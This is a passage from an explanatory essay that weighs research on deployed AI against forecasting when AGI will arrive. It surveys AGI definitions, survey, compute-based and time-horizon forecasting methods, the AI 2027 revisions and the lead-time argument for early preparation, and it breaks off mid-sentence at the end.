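# Should research on AI already in use take priority over forecasting when AGI will arrive?

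## What is being compared, and how did the dispute arise?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when such AI will arrive. It can be a single year, but careful forecasters usually give probabilities over many years, such as a 50 per cent chance by 2035. Deployment research is the empirical study of AI systems already in use and their effects on workers, public bodies, courts and public debate.

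Some scholars want research effort to shift from forecasting when AGI will arrive to studying AI already in use. They argue that nobody can settle the arrival date and that AI is meanwhile changing institutions that few people are studying closely. Others answer that some preparations take years and that some dangers appear before a product goes on sale, so a government that waits until effects have been measured may act too late.

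Some AI research is neither forecasting nor the study of systems in use. For example, a laboratory may test whether an existing but unreleased model can help write malicious software. Such tests matter to the dispute because they can reveal a danger before deployment and without a forecast.

### What counts as AGI

Forecasters do not all mean the same thing by the term. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, adopt a definition close to the one above and list seven others. Under some of these, a system would have to:

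- match or exceed the best human professionals, and not merely typical ones, at virtually all cognitive tasks;
- match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory (GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57);
- set and pursue complex goals without people specifying the method;
- automate nearly all AI research, so that AI systems produce better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement;
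- change the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Other definitions use economic measures. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, mentions thresholds of $100 billion in profits and 10 per cent growth in world GDP. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* counts only cognitive work, which excludes plumbing and nursing. It describes arrival between 2030 and 2040 as plausible and an earlier date as possible.

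The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap in one place to the extra time deployment takes, and in another to the wording of the questions. Either way, readers can learn little from a timeline unless they know what the forecasters were asked to predict.

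### Three stages, three dates

Even with an agreed definition, "arrival" can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- Capability: a system that can do the work exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Deployment: people use the capability in widespread products or workflows, but broad social effects have yet to appear.
- Societal transformation: AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

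Their example is a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when the technology will exist and the economist is predicting when it will change employment. A company might finish a system in 2030 that can do most office work, but insurers, hospitals and ministries would then have to buy it, check it, settle who is liable for its mistakes and reorganise their staff around it. If that takes most of the 2030s, the employment statistics may not show a large change until the mid-2040s.

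The length of the gap is uncertain. American manufacturers adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months, although that figure measures deployment rather than what the use has changed. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that past gaps will hold for AI, partly because a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment.

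Most AGI forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, whereas deployment research can begin only once people use a system. A finding that today's chatbots have barely changed employment is therefore weak evidence against AGI in 2030, and the finding could still be correct if AGI did arrive then.

### What "priority" can mean

A person who says that deployment research should take priority may be asking for any of four things.

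Giving research priority can mean giving it a larger share of funding. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, calls on researchers and funders to shift their focus from "centralized autonomous general intelligence" to technologies that extend human cooperation. This proposal concerns what people build as well as what they study.

Another is a larger share of researchers, which more money does not automatically bring. In a keynote talk, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argued that mapping AI's effects will take the social sciences as well as computer science, and that the social sciences "aren't anywhere near ready to do the job". If he is right, a funder who doubled the budget for field studies next year might find too few people able to run them.

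Priority can also mean more of policymakers' attention. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, for example, argues that the promise that AGI will arrive soon is skewing debates about how AI affects society. A legislature could correct that without redirecting any research funding.

Finally, priority can mean giving one kind of research more weight as evidence. If a forecast and a field study support different choices, someone has to judge which should count for more.

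Someone can consistently accept one of these and reject another. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasting methods as immature and advise governments not to plan around a single date, so they give any particular forecast limited weight. That immaturity is also why they want funders to spend more on forecasting, including on independent checks of the most influential models. Conversely, an official in a labour ministry might trust workplace studies over any forecast and still think that such studies already have enough money.

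### From factions to research methods

The dispute is older than current AI systems. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) described two camps among AI experts: "futurists", who thought attention should go to radically transformative AI in the long term, and "presentists", who thought it should go to existing and near-term AI. Baum traced the futurists to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. The presentists emerged when early predictions of human-level AI failed and most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, so distrust of forecasts was part of their outlook from the beginning. Some researchers also feared that talking about advanced AI would make them seem less respectable.

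The dispute intensified after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and a technique called deep learning was producing rapid gains. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in The New York Times that fear of superhuman machines distracted from the discrimination that AI systems might already be worsening. Her examples included racial bias that investigative journalists had found in software already being used to assess offenders in the United States. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

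Baum based his two camps on reading, observation and conversation rather than a survey, and he acknowledged that some experts supported both claims. He thought it was more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from people who develop it to benefit society.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves. In their analysis, "near-term" and "long-term" run together four distinctions:

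- capabilities: whether research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further ahead;
- certainty: whether it concerns well-understood issues or speculative ones;
- extremity: whether it covers effects of every size or gives preference to very large ones.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a project can rank high on one scale and low on another. Current algorithms might, for instance, entrench inequality for generations. Researchers who sort themselves into two camps may neglect such long-term effects of present capabilities. Research on AI already in use need not be short-sighted, since a study of how courts use AI this year may bear on how courts work in 2050.

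*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, a related essay from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, connects the problem to the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them. Critics of forecasting tend to stress how hard prediction is, while people who favour early preparation stress the danger of acting too late. The essay recommends work on the next 5 to 15 years as a compromise. Research on that period can start from current trends, and the effects may not yet be entrenched.

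The best-known clash came in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It gave no date for AGI. It asked developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and it also called for new regulators, audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute now counts 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

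Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the letter on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). The letter had cited one of their earlier papers. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but objected to its emphasis on "hypothetical risks" from powerful digital minds. They thought the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them responsible for their products' output.

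The signatories had raised the subject of machine-made propaganda, so the charge that their letter addressed none of these harms was slightly exaggerated, but they had written nothing about exploited workers or stolen data. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter "asserts a set of priorities". The dispute was mainly about which harms deserved policymakers' attention. Neither side said much about how researchers should study AI.

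That changed in 2025 and 2026. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) rejected the habit of discussing large models as intelligent agents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute a month later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They later argued that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) noted. By contrast, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, presented a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi complained that "irresolvable fights about the exact timeline" impede the study of what is happening to institutions now.

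Gebru and her colleagues had objected that attention to the future overlooked people whom AI was already harming. Farrell and Shalizi object on methodological grounds that arguments over when AGI will arrive do not end and crowd out questions that research can answer.

Some critics of the AGI milestone still want research on the future, though. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They want evidence on how fast AI spreads, what holds it back, and the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

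### A separate question from danger

Whether to argue about when AGI will arrive and whether to worry about it are separate questions, as an exchange from 2016 shows. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing survey data in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for danger never assumed that superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk at that time. Some of Baum's futurists would think the risk worth attention even if the technology were centuries away.

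Morris (2026) makes a similar separation in *VET*, which presents a scheme for classifying public claims about AI. One dimension is valence, broadly whether a claim presents AI as good or bad, and another is trajectory, or where AI is heading.

Some people also combine views from the old camps. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political theorist Danielle Allen both signed the 2023 letter and helped write *How AI Fails Us*. They supported a pause on safety grounds and also wanted researchers to stop pursuing autonomous general intelligence.

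In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their argument for slow effects on the labour market but expects serious danger from cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concede that the two matters rest on different arguments. Effects on jobs depend on how fast organisations adopt AI, but an attacker can use it without waiting for them. On misuse, they disagree with Thompson about whether society can build good enough defences without extraordinary government intervention, such as restrictions on what companies may release.

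Someone can also badly want to know when AGI will arrive without fearing it at all, as an investor in data centres might.

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect how urgent it seems to prepare for its dangers. A person who expects sudden progress within a few years has a stronger reason to prepare now than one who expects decades of gradual change. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, put AGI one to four years away, and that preparation would then have to happen very quickly or might come too late. Someone who fears AI but distrusts timelines still has to decide how fast to act. Sarma and colleagues advise preparing for several possible arrival dates, including early ones, without waiting for experts to agree on which is most likely.

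## How are AGI arrival dates forecast, and how accurate have the forecasts been?

Forecasters mainly estimate when AGI will arrive by surveying AI researchers, pooling predictions on public platforms, modelling the growth of computing power, or extending a measured trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. These methods rely on data and judgement to different degrees.

### Surveys of AI researchers

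The estimates of 2047 and 2116 mentioned earlier come from a long-running series of surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how likely certain kinds of AI were to exist by various future years. Averaging the answers gives a single curve. The "median" is the year in which that curve reaches 50 per cent, so half of the probability lies after it.

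Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is odd because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, they could presumably fill every occupation by about then too. The order of the questions may explain the gap better than slow deployment does, since the questionnaire told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Before estimating a date for full automation, the 774 respondents estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Having just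 thought about the hardest job to automate may well lead someone to choose a later year.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey in the series, also found this gap. Its 352 respondents, 21 per cent of the researchers contacted, expected full automation to come much later than machines that beat people at every task. Their combined forecast gave full automation a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 122 years.

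According to Sarma and colleagues, wording can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The estimate moved by about that much between the two surveys, from 2060 to 2047. The direction of the move is better evidence than the year, since a bias in the wording would affect both surveys.

More than 1,000 researchers answered a newer survey in December 2024. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Publishing research on AI apparently does not make someone good at predicting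 its progress, even on a question much narrower than AGI.

### Forecasting platforms

On a platform such as Metaculus, someone has to write criteria defining exactly what counts as an event before volunteers can predict when it will happen. The volunteers revise their predictions as news comes in. The platform combines the individual forecasts and scores the forecasters once the question closes.

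The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 70 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

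Prediction markets reward accurate forecasts with money instead of a score. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event occurs, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability.

Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates for "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. Forecasts on platforms like Metaculus change with the news much faster than surveys do. However, scoring improves forecasts only if questions close, and a question about AGI may stay open for decades. Until it closes, forecasters get no feedback on it, and readers can judge them only by their record on other subjects. Prediction markets have a further problem with distant events, because a trader who is right about 2045 may have to leave money tied up until then.

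### Models based on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the landmark AGI forecast of the early 2020s. It treated the arrival date as a matter of supply and demand for computation, or "compute". The method had four steps:

1. Take the amount of computation used to train a leading model. GPT-3 had needed about 10²³ operations.
2. Estimate how much AGI would need. Nobody knew, so Cotra took several guesses inspired by biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and gave each a weight.
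3. Project how fast the supply would grow. This depends on how much companies spend, how cheap computation becomes and how much more efficiently new algorithms use it. The product of all three is called effective compute.
4. Find the year in which the supply reaches the requirement.

If growth is steady, the last step is a short calculation:

years needed = log(compute required ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

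Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast gave a median arrival date in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's retrospective, credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come from more computation and with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. Her figures for spending and the price of computation were close to the actual figures.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms improve. She assumed that they would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but in a 2025 review of the data, John Crox put the figure at about 200 per cent, a threefold gain. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for AGI, partly because researchers can't aim directly at a system that nobody has built,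 as they can at a simple benchmark. Researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

A simplified example shows how much the rate of algorithmic improvement affects the forecast. Suppose that AGI needs ten billion times the effective compute now available, and that companies use 3.6 times as much raw computation each year as the year before. If algorithms improve by 30 per cent a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold annually and AGI arrives in about 15 years. If they improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 10.8-fold and AGI arrives in less than 10.

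Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had already revised her own estimate to 2040. The blog Astral Codex Ten considers the original date no longer plausible, but nobody can show it was wrong until AGI arrives or the 2050s pass. So far the data have tested only the third step. The requirement in the second step is still a guess, and the blog says Cotra's anchors look about right partly because of how far AI "feels" from the goal.

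### Extrapolating time horizons

METR's method starts with what AI systems can do now, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete, rather than with comparisons to the brain. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses length on the grounds that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

METR has people with suitable expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

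chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the system's time horizon, and b describes how sharply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts it at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On those figures, the doubling time was about six months between GPT-4 and o1 and less than four months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

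To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a target length and counts the doublings needed to reach it:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, an AI system would reach the target in about 9.5 months, in September 2027. If the doubling time lengthened to 7 months, close to its pace between GPT-4 and o1, it would take about 18 months.

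Errors in the current horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In the example, an error of that size would move the date by about four months.

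Estimates for an individual model can be much less precise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its limit was. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that even its revised set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. The November update added longer tasks.

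Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent acceleration still looks real, because AI systems crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024 and then improved faster on the harder one. But a straight line on METR's chart need not represent steady progress in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the measure.

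### What the extrapolation leaves out

A system with a horizon of 167 hours would still fail half of the month-long tasks it attempted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50 per cent a low bar and notes that METR has no figures for 95 or 99 per cent. METR does publish horizons for 80 per cent. By Todd's account, the 80 per cent horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours at 50 per cent. If both horizons grow at the same rate, this fourfold gap means the 80 per cent horizon will reach 167 hours two doublings, or about seven months, after the 50 per cent horizon does.

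METR's tasks are also less messy than most work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few require care with scarce resources or carry a penalty for a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

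Figures from inside an AI company suggest that he is right about the level of ability but goes too far in his claim about the trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were improving fast at real work, but they still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks while the best models' horizon on METR's tasks was approaching 27 hours.

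At METR's doubling time, a forecaster who took 3 hours as the current horizon would expect AI to manage month-long tasks in about 21 months, rather than 9.5. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even this pace is too fast. He found that in the OpenAI data, the horizon for real work at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply.

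Work without checkable answers is even harder to forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

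*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a more demanding test. The team took the questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped these after trying them on poor or artificial data, and stopped with more than half of their budget for calls to AI models unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work they were judging. Still, a test with automatic scoring could easily miss failures of judgement like these.

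The calculation also leaves out adoption: it gives a date for a capability, and organisations might take years to use it.

Finally, nobody knows what task length would amount to AGI. The AI 2027 team has had this problem with a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They also began using two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their engineers.

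### Early predictions of human-level AI

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor track record. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates. The predictions that were still open also looked much like those that had already failed.

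The habit Armstrong and Sotala found, of expecting AGI in about 20 years, does not explain why recent forecasts have become shorter. If forecasters always expected AGI in 20 years, the predicted date would move one year later every year. Recent dates have instead moved earlier, and the median in the main survey moved 13 years earlier between one survey and the next. Armstrong and Sotala's finding is still a good reason to distrust any confident date, particularly one that rests on a person's authority.

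### How the AI 2027 authors changed their dates

*AI 2027* has been followed by published revisions every few months, so outsiders can see what changed the forecasters' minds. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid 2028, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained.

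Kokotajlo changed his forecast partly because of new data. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had kept up the fast trend, so he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple extrapolation, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 is 1.6 doublings, at four months each). Roughly a third of the revision could therefore have come from his new judgement of what an automated coder needs.

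The largest revision came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all said they now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given this a 50 per cent chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

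They gave a 35 to 65 per cent probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. That milestone is closer to what most people mean by AGI.

Outsiders would find it hard to check the evidence for such a large change. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. METR's estimate was also imprecise, as it would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

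Small differences in assumptions have large effects at this point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration in AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is disputed. If the next improvements are harder to find, or if research depends on judgement that AI still lacks, faster coding may produce only a modest gain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent and thought some people were overreacting.

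Even a good forecaster sometimes has to revise a forecast. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 per cent chance to acceleration on this scale, but events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 4 per cent chance still happen 4 per cent of the time. However, Lifland's median moved three years in three months, so a planner who had adopted the August date would have had to start again in November.

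### How forecasts from 2025 turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but people have made many predictions about smaller steps. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of these predictions with what had happened. He looked at his own March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030, statements by the heads of AI companies, *AI 2027*, and a forecasting panel called LEAP, which he had joined in August 2025. LEAP collects estimates from AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events.

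| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
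| Share of work tasks done with AI, by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Overall, events had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which made the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts even though its revenue figure was too low. Most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by then.

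Todd identifies two mistakes in his early forecasts. He assumed a rate of progress halfway between the old rate and the faster one that began in 2024. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 per cent can be as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so AI may be close to solving a test on which it barely scores.

Cotra later made a similar error. On 14 January 2026 she published predictions for the year, and in February she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative.

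Todd's review is good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in this period, but weaker evidence about who will be right next. He was marking his own work along with other people's, some of his 2025 statements were too informal to score precisely, and he did not apply one scoring rule to every group. The six underestimates were also not all independent, because faster progress in training models to reason raised scores in both mathematics and programming. Anyone who predicted fast progress on every question would have done well in those 18 months, whether or not they understood why it was happening.

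The superforecasters had a good record in geopolitics but did poorly on AI. A good record on next year's benchmark scores may likewise fail to carry over to AGI, which is further away and involves abilities that the benchmarks do not measure. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check whether events that AGI forecasters call 50 per cent likely happen half the time. Forecasts may also change the investment and policy that the outcome depends on.

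### Is AGI definite enough to forecast?

Some critics think better methods would not improve the forecasts, because AGI is not well defined. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that common use of the term creates an "illusion of consensus", in which people seem to agree on a goal but differ over what it is and why anyone should want it.

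Part of the problem is the word "general", by which researchers may mean at least eight things, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and whether it can cope with tasks unlike those it was trained on. A system might do well on one and badly on another. Choosing among these meanings also involves values. OpenAI's definition, for example, refers to "economically valuable work", which makes market value the test of which work counts.

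Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mainly argue that AI researchers should pursue several specific goals instead of a single vague one, but their warning that vague concepts lead to claims nobody can refute also applies to forecasting. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 without saying what would count as AGI can announce success when a chatbot passes some impressive test, or deny failure by pointing to the progress made.

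Sarma and colleagues agree that unclear definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement over dates, and they tie their own definition to measurable performance at work. But they reply that people who share a definition, work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, so some of the dispute is about the world rather than definitions. They add that estimates have moved earlier under several definitions, by 13 years for machines that beat people at every task and by 48 years for full automation. They therefore consider the shift towards earlier dates reliable, but not the exact year.

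The first point is persuasive, but the second is weaker than it looks because the estimates are not independent. Both survey figures come from questioning the same profession at the same time. Users of forecasting platforms read the surveys and the compute models, and AI 2027 bases its model on METR's time horizons. If a few impressive products or one influential chart misled everyone, all the dates would still move together.

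Forecasters can answer the objection more directly by predicting narrower events. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or for the share of AI research done by AI to pass 50 per cent. Observers can show such a forecast to be wrong if someone has decided beforehand how to measure the result. The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are more specific milestones than AGI, but whether either has been reached depends on what a company would rather give up, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

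## What is the case for putting forecasting first?

Three arguments support putting forecasting first. Some preparations would take too long if they began only after AI's effects were observed. Some capabilities matter before anyone outside the developer can use them. And if AI is speeding up AI research, the effects seen so far may be a poor guide to the next few years. Sarma and colleagues make versions of all three arguments, although they would still base most labour policy on changes in jobs and wages.

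### Preparations that take years

The lead-time argument runs as follows:

1. Some defences, such as laws, technical standards, trained staff and safety research, take years to build.
2. The first observed harm would give less warning than that.
3. The harm done in the meantime would be serious.
4. Therefore someone has to start building before there are effects to observe, and has to rely on an expectation about the future.

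Sarma and colleagues apply this argument to unemployment. Better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all need years of legislative and administrative work. A government that waited for mass job losses before starting would leave workers unprotected when they most needed help.

The same argument applies in computer security, over shorter periods. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a similar official statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Both warnings are forecasts of a particular threat, not of AGI. Some of the companies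 sell AI and security products, so their warning should be treated with some caution.

A recent discovery in cryptography shows how much an early start can matter. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

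Replacements were ready because cryptographers had been preparing for a different danger, a quantum computer large enough to break much of the cryptography now in use. Nobody knows when someone will build one. NIST, the US standards agency, invited cryptographers to propose resistant algorithms in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. The new weaknesses do not affect those standards, which rely on different mathematics. Three days before the companies disclosed their findings, the US government had urged organisations to adopt the standards faster. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also backed, supported that call.

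Cryptography needs an especially early start because an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them years later. The latest safe date to begin is therefore:

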